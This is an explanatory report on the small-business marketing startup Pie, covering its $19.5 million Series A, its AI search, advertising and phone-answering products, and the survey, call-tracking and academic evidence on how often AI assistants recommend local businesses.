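# Pie's $19.5 million funding round and the evidence on getting small firms found by AI search

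## The funding round, the company and its three products

Pie is a New York company that sells marketing and phone-answering services to small local businesses such as nail salons, auto repair shops and gyms. On June 30, 2026, it announced a $19.5 million funding round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed Venture Partners. SiliconANGLE's *Pie launches with $19.5M to bring AI marketing to small businesses* (2026) put the company's total funding at $23.7 million, so Pie had raised about $4.2 million before. The Next Web's *Pie raises $19.5M to keep small businesses visible in AI search* (2026), published a day later, linked the company to a change in how people look for a shop. Some people who used to search Google now ask an AI assistant, a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity that answers questions in its own words. Pie charges businesses to help them appear in those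 answers. It also runs their local advertising, and with the June announcement it launched an AI that answers their phone calls.

The round is a Series A, a young company's first large round of venture capital, usually raised after its first products have found customers. Pie shipped its first product in late 2025 and says it had thousands of customers by the time of the announcement, most of them through word of mouth. Most published figures about Pie come from the company, its investors or its partners. Two unrelated companies share the name. One is an events app that raised its own Series A in September 2024 and had raised $24 million in total by then, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024). The other is an insurer for small businesses listed in the software directory SaaS Browser.

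Pie was already fairly visible before its June 30 launch, though the press reports also describe it as coming out of "stealth", the startup term for doing business without publicity. The web designer WenLaunch (2026) posted its work on Pie's website on April 17, ten weeks before the launch, and the site already had product pages for Ads, AI Search and Voice AI. Pie also had thousands of paying shops before the launch. On June 30, it named its investors and began seeking publicity.

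### Investors and founders

Besides Lightspeed, the investors named in the round were Capital One Ventures, WEX Venture Capital, F-Prime Capital, Commerce Ventures and SciFi VC, the firm of PayPal and Affirm founder Max Levchin. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) singled out Capital One and WEX, payments companies that already process card sales for small merchants or issue cards to their owners. Pie wants to sell to the same merchants.

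The venture firm Mercury Fund had backed Pie earlier. According to its *Closing the Attribution Gap*, the firm's partners knew Syed Ali, now Pie's chief executive, through one of the fund's own investors, who had grown up with him. The partners say they had been thinking about the same problem for years and signed a term sheet within days of looking seriously at the plan. This first investment therefore backed two people and an idea, and came too early to count as evidence that the product works.

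The other founder is Akhil Mantripragada, the chief technology officer. He and Ali founded Pie in 2025, according to Lightspeed's portfolio entry *Pie*, PPC Land and Digital Transactions' *Eye on AI* (2026). They had met at Toast, which makes the software and payment systems that restaurants use at the till. Both worked in the group that developed new lines of business, where Ali ran business development and judged which ideas Toast should build, and Mantripragada led the engineers who built them. Their team launched three products, including Benchmarking, which PPC Land describes as Toast's first AI product. It let a restaurant compare its performance with that of similar restaurants and use the comparison when setting prices. The Next Web traces the idea for Pie to the time when the two were building an AI product for restaurants.

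Accounts of the founders' careers before Toast conflict. SiliconANGLE, The Next Web and PPC Land all say both men worked at Square, the payments company. The two investors that describe them separately place only Ali there. Lightspeed's *America Runs on Small Business* (2026) lists Square only in his background. Mercury Fund adds that he led payments strategy and partnerships at Square, while Mantripragada came to Toast as a serial founder who had already taken two companies to successful exits. The investors' version is probably right. "Square and Toast" accurately describes the pair's combined experience, and a reporter could easily have applied it to each founder.

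The difference is somewhat relevant to Pie. Square and Toast both reach shopkeepers through checkout equipment and software, and at Square, Ali worked on winning over the platforms that small businesses use. Pie sells in much the same way, partly through vertical software (business software made for a single trade).

### How a customer finds a nail salon

For years, someone who had moved to a new neighborhood and wanted a manicure would have searched Google for "manicure near me", looked at the map, read some reviews, picked a salon and called. Kukui's *Your Customers are Using AI Too* describes the same steps for finding a repair shop.

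Whether a given salon got that call depended on two things. One was its business listing, the entry on Google, Yelp or a similar directory that gives a firm's address, hours, phone number and reviews. (Google's version is the Business Profile.) The other was its place in the local pack, the short list of nearby businesses that Google shows with a map for a local search. A salon outside the local pack was at a disadvantage, but the customer could still find it by scrolling down, opening Yelp or noticing an ad. She had a list of candidates and narrowed it down herself.

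In AI search, an assistant or a search engine looks up pages and listings and writes one answer from them, so much of the narrowing down happens before the customer sees anything. If she asks for a good nail salon that is open on Sunday, the reply may be a few sentences that name two or three places. She can get such a reply without going to a chatbot, because Google now often puts a generated answer, called an AI Overview, at the top of its results page, above the local pack, the ads and the ordinary links. Kukui notes that these answers sometimes recommend businesses by name. A customer can still find the seventh salon on a ranked list, but if an answer names only three, she has no way of knowing that the seventh was a candidate.

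Customers still use Google, though. Kukui calls a Google search the most common route, even though it has good reason to play up the change. The marketing agency SearchLab describes people who get a shortlist from ChatGPT and then look up the names on Google. There, the salon's reviews, photographs and opening hours matter as much as they always did, so the assistant has mainly changed which businesses people look up.

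In some cases the software also makes the inquiry. Google offers a feature in Search that contacts several local businesses for the user to ask about prices and open slots, so a business may receive an automated phone call. Google gives hair salon appointments, car maintenance and pet grooming as examples.

This has produced a trade called generative engine optimization, or GEO, which means changing a firm's web pages, listings or reviews so that AI search mentions the firm more often. The older craft of getting a web page to rank well in a search engine is called search engine optimization, or SEO. In its guide to GEO for small businesses, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that those who ignore the practice may miss major opportunities.

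Despite the new name, it is unclear how much GEO differs from SEO, at least for a salon. Technology Therapy Group, another agency, mostly recommends routine upkeep: keeping the hours and services in the Google Business Profile up to date, filling in the questions and answers, and replying to reviews. The agency says Google's AI tools use the profile as a main input for local recommendations, and it cites guidance on AI search that Google updated in June 2026. Relevance's *The complete guide to AI visibility for local and service businesses* goes further and argues that AI visibility results from good local SEO and a well-kept reputation, and is not a separate channel. If that is right, a salon that buys GEO is paying largely for work it should have been doing already, though that can still be worth the money to an owner who never gets round to it.

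### What each product does for the salon

Pie's product for this problem, AI Search, is meant to get the salon named when somebody asks ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity for a recommendation. Mercury Fund also lists Gemini. The public descriptions of how AI Search works are short and sound much like the housekeeping above. Lightspeed writes that Pie keeps a business's listings current so that the owner does not have to. PYMNTS's *Pie Raises $19 Million to Bring AI to Main Street Businesses*, drawing on the company's press release, mentions optimizing profiles and creating content for local discovery.

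Suppose the salon's listing gives last year's hours and omits gel nails. An assistant relying on that listing will probably leave the salon out when someone asks for gel nails on a Sunday evening. Pie can correct the listing and publish a page about gel nails, which changes what an assistant finds about the salon, but it cannot control the answer. PPC Land makes the same point more harshly, calling the ranking mechanics of these answers "unstable and largely undocumented".

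The second product, Growth, places the salon's ads on Google Maps, Yelp and Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods. According to Ali's podcast interview in Audible's *An Amazing New Marketing Tool*, the owner links her Google Business Profile, and an AI agent then writes the ad text, picks the keywords and chooses which competitors to target. Mercury Fund counts 5 steps to set up a Google campaign through Pie, compared with 18 without it. The ads can also include live offers. In Mercury Fund's example, a repair shop shows "$10 off your first diagnostic" to a driver searching on Google Maps. The fund says Pie was first to market with such offers.

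Growth also uses data from the point-of-sale system, the software that records what each customer pays. Lightspeed complains that ordinary ad platforms charge for clicks but have no record of whether anyone came in and bought something, while the point-of-sale data that would show this goes unused. Pie combines ad and point-of-sale data, so it can give more of the budget to the ads that seem to bring in paying customers and cut the rest. On the podcast, Ali recommended that owners cap spending at $15 a day, saying that returns fall off above that.

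Mercury Fund calls the resulting attribution "automatic and precise". It may be precise about which customers saw an ad and later paid, but it doesn't establish that the ad brought them in. A woman who saw the salon's ad on Tuesday and paid for a manicure on Thursday might have been going anyway, particularly if she had typed the salon's name into Google Maps. Measuring what the ad added requires comparing customers who saw it with similar customers who didn't.

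Front Desk, the newest of the three, is a voice agent, an AI system that talks with callers by phone and can act on what they say. It answers at any hour, replies to questions and books appointments, so a manicurist doesn't have to stop working on a client to pick up the phone. Although Pie launched it on June 30, the Voice AI page on the company's April website suggests that Pie had planned it as part of the set for some time.

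The argument for selling the three together is that ads and AI answers bring in phone calls, and the money spent on them is wasted if nobody picks up. PPC Land notes that this is an old observation in local search but considers the package unusual because most vendors sell either visibility or call handling. Some of Pie's customers belong to large chains. Sheena, in *Marketing startup Pie attracts latest investor*, found Supercuts, Massage Envy and European Wax Center among the clients on Pie's website, and one of the customers Mercury Fund quotes is a franchisee with 65 Supercuts salons.

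The investors hope Pie will expand well beyond its three products. Mercury Fund describes a future Pie with more AI agents for email and text-message marketing, customer support and bookkeeping. Aaron Frank, the Lightspeed partner on the deal, has likewise spoken of a platform for more of a shop's daily operations. Lightspeed expects the service to improve through what it calls "Small Business recursive self-improvement", which means only that Pie applies what it learns while winning customers for one business to the next. Lightspeed does not discuss what happens when two salons on the same street are both clients. Better listings and ads for both may bring some new customers to the street, but they won't add places to an AI answer that names three salons.

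### After the launch

On August 4, 2026, five weeks after the Series A, Pie announced an investment from Amex Ventures, the venture capital arm of American Express. On the same day, it gave details of a partnership with MoeGo, which makes software for pet grooming and boarding businesses. Pie did not publish its valuation or say whether the investment extended the Series A or was separate from it. It also declined to disclose the amount, Sheena reported in the trade publication Marketing Brew.

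In Localogy's *Amex Ventures Investment in Pie Fuels SMB Intelligent Automation* (2026), Ali said the investment would help Pie reach more businesses "through the platforms they already use". Localogy expected new hires in product and business development to follow. At least three of Pie's investors, including Amex, are payments companies, and PPC Land took this as a sign that Pie's next sales channels will come from such companies. That is a plausible guess. In its own statement, Amex Ventures praised Pie's tools for merchants and said it looked forward to supporting the team, but did not mention offering Pie to American Express's merchants.

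Ali later discussed the investment in a short interview, NYSE's *Pie CEO Syed Ali Breaks Down Importance of Latest Investment* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Amex money is the latest funding Pie has made public. The usual total of $23.7 million dates from June and excludes it, so Pie has probably raised somewhat more.

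## Results reported by Pie, its partners and its customers

When Pie announced the Amex investment in August, Ali told Localogy that AI for small businesses should "be judged by whether it delivers calls, bookings, and revenue". Pie has so far published a total for calls and a range for sales growth, but nothing on bookings. The other public results are a few customer stories and some early advertising figures from the software companies Pie works with.

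### More than 100,000 calls

Pie says it has driven more than 100,000 phone calls to small businesses, a figure it gave in June and repeated in August. PPC Land describes it as a running total since Pie's first product came out in late 2025. Localogy attributes the calls to pet-care businesses on MoeGo's software. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Pie was already giving the same figure for all its customers in June, and in August MoeGo was still describing the first few weeks of its rollout.

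Pie says only that it has "thousands" of customers. If it has 2,000, about the fewest that word allows, 100,000 calls is an average of 50 each. If it has 5,000, the average is 20. A salon that joined in December and had received 50 calls by the end of June was getting about seven a month, which a busy owner might barely notice, but the owner would notice 50 calls in June alone. Pie has not published when its customers joined, so the average could describe either case.

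It is also unclear what Pie counts as a call. Tekmetric, a Pie partner that makes software for auto repair shops, sells local ads with call tracking and discloses more about what it counts. According to Tekmetric's *Google Business Profile (GBP) Issues*, its reports include calls of 0 seconds, where the caller hung up before connecting or tapped the button by accident. Pie may well filter these out. Some of the calls that do connect will come from existing customers changing appointments or from salespeople, so the number of calls doesn't show how many new clients a business gained.

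An owner can check her own calls, bookings and direction requests in Google Analytics, which has imported them from Business Profiles since June 8, 2026, according to PPC Land. The import covers only the past six months, so an owner who wants to compare results from before and after signing up with Pie should save the old figures when she joins.

### Sales growth of 15% to 20%

In June, Pie said its customers "typically" see sales rise 15% to 20% year over year. By August, it was saying that "many" customers had achieved this. PPC Land noted the change and interprets the June wording as a claim about the median customer and the August wording as a claim about a group of unknown size. Localogy's version of the August announcement is weaker still, referring only to "individual" businesses. "Many" could mean 200 customers out of 2,000, even if the other 1,800 had flat sales. Unless Pie publishes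 the distribution, the August wording is safer to rely on.

Comparing May 2026 with May 2025 is reasonable because it removes most of the seasonal swing. PPC Land's objection that Pie hasn't ruled out seasonality is therefore weaker than its objections about price changes and local market conditions. A salon that raises its prices by 8% and keeps all its clients has 8% sales growth without any more appointments. If a salon was growing 12% a year before it signed up and 17% afterward, signing up probably accounts for only about five points of the 17% growth its owner can truthfully report.

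Pie had been selling its product for only about seven months when it first published the range. No customer could yet have compared a full year with Pie to a full year without it, so the growth figures must cover a shorter period, which Pie doesn't specify.

### A nail salon and 65 hair salons

The most detailed customer story comes from a Los Angeles salon. According to The Next Web, its owner told the business magazine Inc. that Pie costs her $359 a month and that the salon now takes in an extra $10,000 to $12,000 each month. The growth allowed her to hire more people and put in more nail tables.

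Each dollar she paid Pie therefore came with $28 to $33 in new sales. That ratio somewhat overstates her return, since sales are not profit and the $359 may not include what she spends on ads. Suppose that half of every sale goes on wages and supplies, and that she spends another $450 a month on ads, the most Ali recommends, at $15 a day. Her monthly cost is then $809, and she needs about $1,600 in extra sales to cover it. That is at most a sixth of the increase she reported, so she would be right to keep paying even if Pie caused only a small part of her growth.

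Her result also looks far better than the average customer's. At $50 a visit, $10,000 to $12,000 means 200 to 240 more visits every month, while the average customer may have had 50 calls in total. Walk-ins, online bookings and repeat visits by new clients can explain some of the difference. She would have needed earlier sales of $50,000 to $80,000 a month, or at least 1,000 visits at the same price, for her growth to fall within Pie's range of 15% to 20%. If her sales were lower than that, her salon grew faster than the customers Pie calls typical.

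The time of year could also account for part of the rise. Boulevard, which makes salon software, tells nail salons to expect revenue spikes around proms, graduations and the winter holidays. The Next Web doesn't say which months the owner compared. If she compared January with May, the increase would include the usual spring rise, which Pie didn't cause. The new tables could have contributed too, because they let the salon serve more people on a Saturday, however those people found it.

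The Supercuts account covers more salons but has fewer numbers. Jason Siska, vice president of Moxie Management Group, the franchisee with 65 Supercuts salons, said Pie let his team launch campaigns quickly across all 65 while keeping full control of monthly spending and avoiding agency retainers, according to the marketing training firm LXA. He also said in Pie's June announcement that Moxie consistently sees "measurable results", but gave no measurements. His account is decent evidence that a business with dozens of locations can use Pie without much trouble. It includes no evidence about sales, which Moxie could get fairly easily by running the ads at half its salons and comparing their sales with the rest.

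### Returns on advertising at MoeGo and Tekmetric

Pie's partners report results as return on ad spend, the sales they credit to advertising divided by its cost. In August, MoeGo co-founder Emma Chen said that participating pet-care businesses had averaged 15x in the first few weeks.

More than 10,000 businesses use MoeGo's software, but the company did not disclose how many took part or how widely their results varied. A 15x average could come from ten groomers who spend the same amount, nine of whom get 6x and one 96x. PPC Land adds that MoeGo didn't explain its method, including whether it counted only a customer's first booking or repeat visits as well.

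The cost of the service also changes the figure. MoeGo Ads is almost certainly the product that contains Pie's tools, though MoeGo doesn't name Pie on its pages. MoeGo charges $99 a month per location, plus at least $7 a day for ads. It waives the first month's fee and provides $210 in Google Ads credit, which covers 30 days at the minimum. At 15x, that $210 brings in $3,150, and the owner has paid nothing. If the ads bring in the same amount in the second month, she pays $309 including the fee, so her return is about 10x, which is still very good if the ads caused the sales.

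Tekmetric (2026) announced Digital Ads in April, a product that places repair shops' ads on Google Maps and Yelp. The company published detailed figures for one early campaign, in which $381 of advertising brought in eight new customers, who spent $3,865. The return was about 10x, and each new customer cost $48.

Pie probably runs this product. SiliconANGLE counts Tekmetric among the software companies that embed Pie's tools, and the terms are much the same as MoeGo's. Tekmetric's *Product Overview* lists a fee of $99 a month after a free first month, excluding ad spending. Tekmetric also offered early users $300 in ad credit, the same amount that new Pie customers get through Ali's podcast interview on Audible. The overview includes "menu views" among the actions an ad can produce, which suggests that the list was written for local businesses in general, since repair shops don't usually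 have menus to track. But Tekmetric doesn't name Pie in the release or on these help pages, so the campaign is best treated as a comparable case and not as one of Pie's own results.

Tekmetric also says the campaign "drove" 43 repair orders and $20,769 in monthly revenue. If the ads deserved credit for all of that, the return would be about 55x. But if each of the eight new customers had one repair, the other 35 orders came from existing customers, many of whom would presumably have brought their cars in anyway. Tekmetric sensibly led with the 10x return. The sales behind that figure give a return of about 8x once the $99 fee applies.

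The monthly revenue of $20,769 is probably an estimate, made by multiplying all 43 repair orders by the eight new customers' average bill of $483. The product matches exactly, and it would be quite a coincidence if the other 35 repairs had the same average. The 10x figure doesn't depend on the monthly revenue.

To connect an ad with a sale, Tekmetric tracks the phone calls the ad produces, matches each caller to a customer record where it can, and looks for a repair order that followed. In its reports on online booking, Tekmetric treats anyone with an earlier repair order at the shop as a returning customer. If Digital Ads follows the same rule, a "new" customer is anyone the shop has no earlier repair order for. Some of the eight may have seen the shop's free listing near the ad and been about to call anyway. The system can also calculate gross profit, which would be more useful to an owner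 deciding whether to continue the ads, but Tekmetric published only revenue.

MoeGo's 15x return looks rather high next to the repair shop's figures. It implies that $5 of advertising brings in a $75 dog groom, while the repair shop paid $48 for each new customer. Ads for groomers may be much better value, or boarding stays with larger bills may have pulled the average up. MoeGo may also have counted regular clients who clicked on an ad. Counting them could raise the repair shop's own return from 10x to 55x. MoeGo's figure is also early. Tekmetric tells shops that the first month gives only a rough indication and that most see their strongest performance after six to eight weeks. If MoeGo's ads follow the same pattern, its average could still rise, though it could also fall once the service reaches beyond the businesses that joined the waiting list for the trial.

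### How far customer stories can be trusted

These stories do show that some owners have had good results while using the service, and they give an idea of how owners use it. Moxie runs ads for dozens of salons without an agency. Jay Demore, who owns the repair shop Demore's Automotive, replaced most of his Google Ads budget with Tekmetric's product, cutting that budget from $1,500–$2,000 a month to around $500. In Tekmetric's release, he says the shop is still bringing in new customers and calls.

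Demore saves at least $1,000 a month, and that saving doesn't depend on any claim about growth. The reason the cut did no obvious harm is less clear. The new ads may bring in more customers per dollar, or the old ones may have brought in very few. He doesn't say how many new customers he got before and after the change, which would help explain it.

WenLaunch describes building the testimonials on Pie's website around Noor Beautique, Tutu School, Salon Lofts and Glow Fit so that the site's strongest evidence would come from owners Pie had "already helped grow". Quoting selected customers is normal marketing, but their stories can't show how often Pie works. If Pie did nothing for 2,000 shops, and one in a hundred had an excellent spring for other reasons, Pie would still have 20 delighted owners to quote.

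Owners who leave don't appear in testimonials. Pie offers a free first month and requires no contract, so leaving is easy. The share of owners who stay once they have to pay would therefore be informative, but Pie hasn't released it. PPC Land expects such figures to be more reliable evidence than any launch announcement. That seems right, although an owner can also stay because the service looks effective on its own dashboard, even if it isn't.

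The timing of an owner's sign-up also matters. Someone who has just hired two manicurists has good reason to advertise, because she needs to fill their chairs. Her sales would probably have risen somewhat without the ads, since she has more staff and may be telling everyone she knows. Other owners will sign up after a period of weak sales. Lightspeed writes in its pitch for Pie that every owner knows "the slow stretch they could never explain". Sales often recover after an unusually slow stretch whatever the owner does, and an owner who bought ads at the low point will naturally credit the ads.

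### Whether Pie improves with each customer

Lightspeed gives no data for its claim that Pie improves with each business it serves, and states in a notice under the post that it has not independently verified information from third parties. The claim is plausible, because after running ads for a few hundred nail salons, Pie should know which search terms tend to bring in paying clients and could start the next salon's campaign with those.

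This differs from learning within one campaign. Tekmetric says the first 10 to 12 days of a new campaign go to finding the right audience and testing where to show the ads. If lessons carry over from earlier customers, later customers should get through that phase faster and pay less for each new client from the start.

Pie could check this with its own records. It could compare what salons that joined in December 2025 paid for each new client in their first eight weeks with what similar salons pay after joining in December 2026. Using the same month keeps the holiday rush from distorting the comparison. The cost might still fall because ads had become cheaper or the underlying AI models had improved, so a better test would be to give a random half of new salons the lessons from earlier customers and withhold them from the other half.

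## How many people ask AI for a local business, and which ones it names

Pie's AI Search is worth paying for only if people near a salon ask AI assistants where to get a manicure and the assistants sometimes name salons like it. Surveys suggest that a large minority of Americans now ask AI about local businesses, but phone and website records show very few customers arriving that way.

### What people report in surveys

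The most quoted figure comes from BrightLocal, which sells software for local search marketing. Its *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the share of consumers using ChatGPT and similar tools for local recommendations rose from 6% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. BrightLocal surveyed a panel of 1,002 US adults through SurveyMonkey, so sampling error is about three points either way. BrightLocal's companion article, *Nearly Half of Consumers are Asking AI for Business Recommendations*, gives the period as the last 12 months but doesn't include the exact question. Use was highest among people aged 30 to 44, at 64%, and lowest among those over 60, at 24%.

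The 45% is believable as the share of people who tried this at least once in a year, but the jump from 6% is harder to accept. In a separate BrightLocal survey from early 2025, 40% of consumers said they actively used generative AI when searching online, so the 6% may have been too low. Other answers also changed a lot that year. Use of Apple Maps for reviews rose from 14% to 27%, use of local news sites fell from 48% to 29%, and the share of people expecting a same-day reply to a review tripled to 19%. So many habits rarely change that fast at once, so part of the rise may come from a change in the panel or the questionnaire.

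L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* (2026) is a useful check because L.E.K. is a management consultancy with no local marketing product to sell. In its April 2026 survey, 40% of Generation Z and 42% of millennials had used AI for shopping, compared with 28% of Generation X and 13% of baby boomers. The average is about 31% if the four groups count equally. That is lower than BrightLocal's figure, even though shopping should be a broader category than finding a local business. Some of the gap may come from wording, because a person looking for a dentist might not call it shopping.

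Yelp and the polling firm Morning Consult got a higher number. According to PPC Land, their April 2026 survey found that 57% of consumers use AI to find local businesses every month, and that 65% of US adults had used an AI search tool in the past six months. If both percentages refer to all adults, nearly nine in ten users of AI search look for a local business with it every month, which seems too high. If the 57% refers only to people who use AI search, the share of all adults is about 37%, and the surveys roughly agree.

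A fair estimate is that between a third and a half of adults occasionally ask AI for a local business. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) cites a figure of about half of US adults using AI chatbots by February 2026, so the share is unlikely to be much higher unless it includes people who see only Google's AI answers. In BrightLocal's survey, 31% had used ChatGPT for local recommendations and 23% had used AI Mode, Google's chat-style version of Search. Pie doesn't list AI Mode among the assistants for AI Search, but the same work on a Google listing should help there too.

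### Few calls and visits come from AI

CallRail, a call-tracking company, gives businesses phone numbers that show which website or ad a caller came from. It examined nearly 20 million inbound calls and found that 0.073%, or about one in 1,370, came from AI search (Wood, 2025, *What 20M calls reveal about the future of customer discovery*). At that rate, a salon that gets 300 calls a month would get one from AI every four or five months. ChatGPT accounted for 90.1% of the AI calls, Perplexity for 6.3%, Gemini for 2.4% and Claude for 1.2%.

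CallRail published those figures in December 2025, and the number has presumably grown since. By July 2026, Invoca (2026), another call-tracking company, had enough calls from ChatGPT to report on them for the first time. Its data covers more than 70 million calls. Of the ChatGPT-referred calls that a person answered, 49% were leads (callers who might buy something), compared with an average of 38% for all answered calls. But 40% of the ChatGPT leads bought or booked during the call, slightly below the usual 42%.

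Multiplying the two rates gives about 20 sales per 100 answered calls from ChatGPT, compared with 16 per 100 overall. ChatGPT's advantage is real but smaller than you might expect from the 49%. Invoca describes the total volume as "still very low", found no measurable volume from any other assistant, and advises businesses not to move much of their budget yet.

Solis found that in April 2026, AI supplied about 0.19% of visits to 40 leading US sites in travel, finance, real estate and retail, while ordinary search supplied about 20.45%. Ahrefs, which sells software for search marketing, found that AI supplied about 0.17% of visits across a wider set of sites. It believes the true figure is higher, because analytics tools record some visits from AI as "direct", the label for visits from people who typed in the address themselves.

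### Why wide use produces so few referrals

The surveys count people who have asked at least once, and the call records count a particular kind of phone call. Most of what happens between the question and the call goes unrecorded. Yext (2026), which sells software for managing business listings, surveyed 3,848 adults in several countries and defined AI users as those who had used a chatbot for local search in the past month. Yext reports that only 5% of AI users go straight from the AI's answer to a purchase. In BrightLocal's survey, 97% of AI users at least sometimes checked a recommendation against real reviews. They often do so on Google, according to Near Media's *Local AI Trust, CTRs Up, Commodity Content, Agentic Search Vision*, and if they call from the listing there, the call log records Google as the source.

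Suppose 10,000 adults live near a nail salon and 4,500 of them ask AI about a local business during the year. Perhaps 300 of those want a nail salon. If the assistants name this salon in a tenth of their answers, 30 people see its name. If 5% of them act on it directly, the salon's records show one or two customers from AI. Another ten might have looked it up on Google and come in. The owner would find out about those ten only by asking new clients how they heard of her. Ahrefs asks its new users that question, and more than 14,000 have named ChatGPT.

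In an Ahrefs study of its own website, *Does AI Search Traffic Convert Better Than Traditional Search?*, Stox found that AI search brought 0.5% of visits and 12.1% of signups over 30 days in mid-2025. Visitors from AI search signed up at 23 times the rate of visitors from ordinary search.

A salon shouldn't expect anything like that. Ahrefs sells to people who work on websites for a living, many of whom probably use ChatGPT all day. Many of its visitors from ordinary search come to read a blog post, which lowers the signup rate for search. Visitors from AI mostly went to the homepage, free tools and product pages, where signing up is the natural next step. Someone who searches Google for a nail salon usually wants a manicure already, so a salon's ordinary search traffic has fewer casual readers to lower its conversion rate.

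Ahrefs can also accept a new user from anywhere at any hour, while a salon needs customers who live nearby and want a time when a chair is free. Even among websites, the advantage varies widely. Microsoft Clarity's *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels (Study)* covers more than 1,200 publisher and news sites and reports a threefold advantage. Invoca's figure of 20 sales against 16 is the better guide for a business that takes bookings by phone.

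### How an assistant answers "best nail salon near me"

When someone asks an AI for a local business, the software either searches the web or answers from what the model learned in training. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) of New York University Abu Dhabi tested how much this matters. They asked the same OpenAI model identical questions about the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, with web search off and then on, and checked the names it gave against official registers.

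Without search, only 11% of the doctors the AI recommended matched a real clinician in the right city. With search, 64% did. Of the restaurants it recommended, 96% were on Google Maps without search and 99.5% with it. The study didn't cover nail salons, but they probably fall between doctors and restaurants, because most have listings and reviews but few have newspaper write-ups.

The assistant also needs a location. A phone app may have the user's position, or the service can estimate it from the internet connection. If the assistant has only the city, it will answer for the whole city, and a salon that would have been one of eight within walking distance becomes one of several hundred.

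Next, the model writes its own search queries and reads what comes back. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test it ran five to seven searches for each answer, which made the searched answers about eight times as expensive as the others ($163 against $20 for the same set of questions). What it can find depends on the company that runs it:

- ChatGPT reads the open web and, under a deal announced in July 2026, licensed data from Yelp. Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026) reported that ChatGPT will use Yelp's reviews, ratings, photos and business details. It will also let users request quotes from local service businesses. The companies didn't disclose the price.
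- Gemini draws on Google Maps, according to SOCi's *2026 Local Visibility Index* (2026). SOCi sells marketing software to companies with many locations.
- Google's AI Mode often supplements Business Profiles with Yelp, as the local search analysts noted in Near Media's *New Yelp Relevance, AIO Contrarians, AI Browsers, ChatGPT 700M*.

BrightLocal warns that ChatGPT and other assistants outside Google can't access Google's reviews. If so, a salon with 400 reviews on Google and six on Yelp would look popular in Gemini's data and obscure in ChatGPT's. According to SOCi, six leading AI platforms outside Google use Yelp's data, as do Apple Maps and Bing.

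The model picks a handful of names from this material and writes a few sentences about each. It may link to Yelp while naming a salon whose own website it never opened, so a citation (the link) and a mention (the name) can go to different businesses. SOCi found that the business information given by ChatGPT and Perplexity was about 68% accurate. Gemini scored 100%, but SOCi checked answers against Google Maps, which is where Gemini gets its data.

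### The sites that answers link to

*The LLMs Have Spoken*, which Foundation Marketing published in May 2026, is the largest count of citations in local answers. Foundation worked with AirOps, which tracks AI visibility, to analyze more than 28 million AI responses and compare how often they linked to six directories in the last quarter of 2025. Yelp had 512,680 citations, 3.4 times as many as the Better Business Bureau in second place. MediaPost says Yelp released the study, and Foundation's article ends by telling owners to claim their Yelp page, so Yelp was evidently closely involved and probably paid for it.

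The total hides large differences between assistants, which PPC Land reported in detail:

| Where the answer appeared | Citations of Yelp | Most cited of the six directories |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 340,721 | Yelp |
| Perplexity | 146,196 | Yelp |
| ChatGPT | 25,681 | Better Business Bureau (68,617) |
| Gemini | 49 | Angi (18,870) |

Before the licensing deal, Yelp came third on ChatGPT, the assistant that produces nearly all the phone calls. The deal may well have changed the order. For a nail salon, Yelp's position was probably already better than the table suggests, because Angi and some of the other directories mainly list plumbers, roofers and similar trades. Beauty and personal care made up 24.1% of Yelp's citations. In that category, Yelp had 9.4 times as many citations as StyleSeat and 12 times as many as Vagaro, two booking services built for salons.

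The study left out Google Maps and Tripadvisor, so "any rival" means the other five directories. It also doesn't show how much Yelp matters in AI answers overall. A companion dataset for September to November 2025 covered 28.5 million questions and 318 million citations. About 300,000 of those citations, or roughly one in a thousand, went to Yelp. Foundation calls the questions local business queries. If most of them were, Yelp would be a minor source, so it is more likely that many had little to do with finding a shop.

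In SOCi's breakdown of the leading sources for local answers, Yelp accounts for 10.5%, behind Google Maps (32.5%), specialist sites (26.3%) and businesses' own websites (23.1%). Claiming a Yelp page is free and probably worth doing, but it may not determine whether ChatGPT names the business.

### Most businesses never get named

SOCi also measured how often assistants recommend particular locations. It sampled about 350,000 locations of 2,751 companies, mostly chains with at least 50 sites. It asked each assistant for ten businesses of the right type in the area and counted a location as recommended if it was among the first five. ChatGPT recommended 1.2% of locations, Perplexity 7.4% and Gemini 11.0%. The same companies appeared in Google's local pack 35.9% of the time, and SOCi concludes that visibility is 30 times harder to achieve in ChatGPT.

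The 1.2% rate is low partly because each answer has room for only a few businesses. If a city has 200 nail salons and only the first five names count, the average salon's rate is 2.5% however good their listings are. That doesn't explain why ChatGPT, with five places, picks chain locations so much less often than a local pack with three. One possible reason is that ChatGPT gives more of its places to independent businesses. SOCi didn't track those, so the 1.2% is little evidence of an independent salon's chances.

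SOCi's figures for ChatGPT also vary widely by trade, from 10.2% in retail to 5.3% for restaurants and 3.1% in financial services. All three are above the overall 1.2%, so unless SOCi calculated the average differently, the rate in its two remaining industries, local services and property management, must be close to zero. Salons would normally count as local services, but some still do well. European Wax Center, a chain on Pie's client list, ranks sixth among all the companies in SOCi's index for overall visibility. Pie can't take much credit for that, because the index came out only a few months after Pie's first product.

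*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) measured what share of an entire local market AI assistants recommend. Pitenin found 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two tourist areas of Bali and collected 2,208 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity over seven days. The questions came from eight imagined customers, such as a couple planning a date and a remote worker who needs good wifi. Together, the four assistants recommended 689 venues and never recommended the other 85.6%. Among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, they left out 72.6%. Norly, the company Pitenin works for, paid for the study and discloses a commercial interest in the subject, but he published his plan before collecting the main data.

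Recommendations were spread fairly widely among the businesses that AI named. The most recommended venue, a coffee shop in Ubud, received only 1.9% of all recommendations, and the top 25 together received 28.5%. Invented names were very rare. Recommending places that had closed was a more common mistake, occurring in 93 of more than 12,000 mentions.

Chen and colleagues, at Northeastern University, ran a bigger test in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They asked five models nearly a million questions about restaurants, changing the age, income, sex and home area of the person asking. On average, a model never named 94.2% of the restaurants and cafés within five kilometers of a neighborhood's center. That probably overstates the problem a little, because the researchers set the models to give the least random answer possible, and ordinary users get more variety. Letting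 one of the models search the web didn't bring in more venues, and in three of the five cities the share it missed went up.

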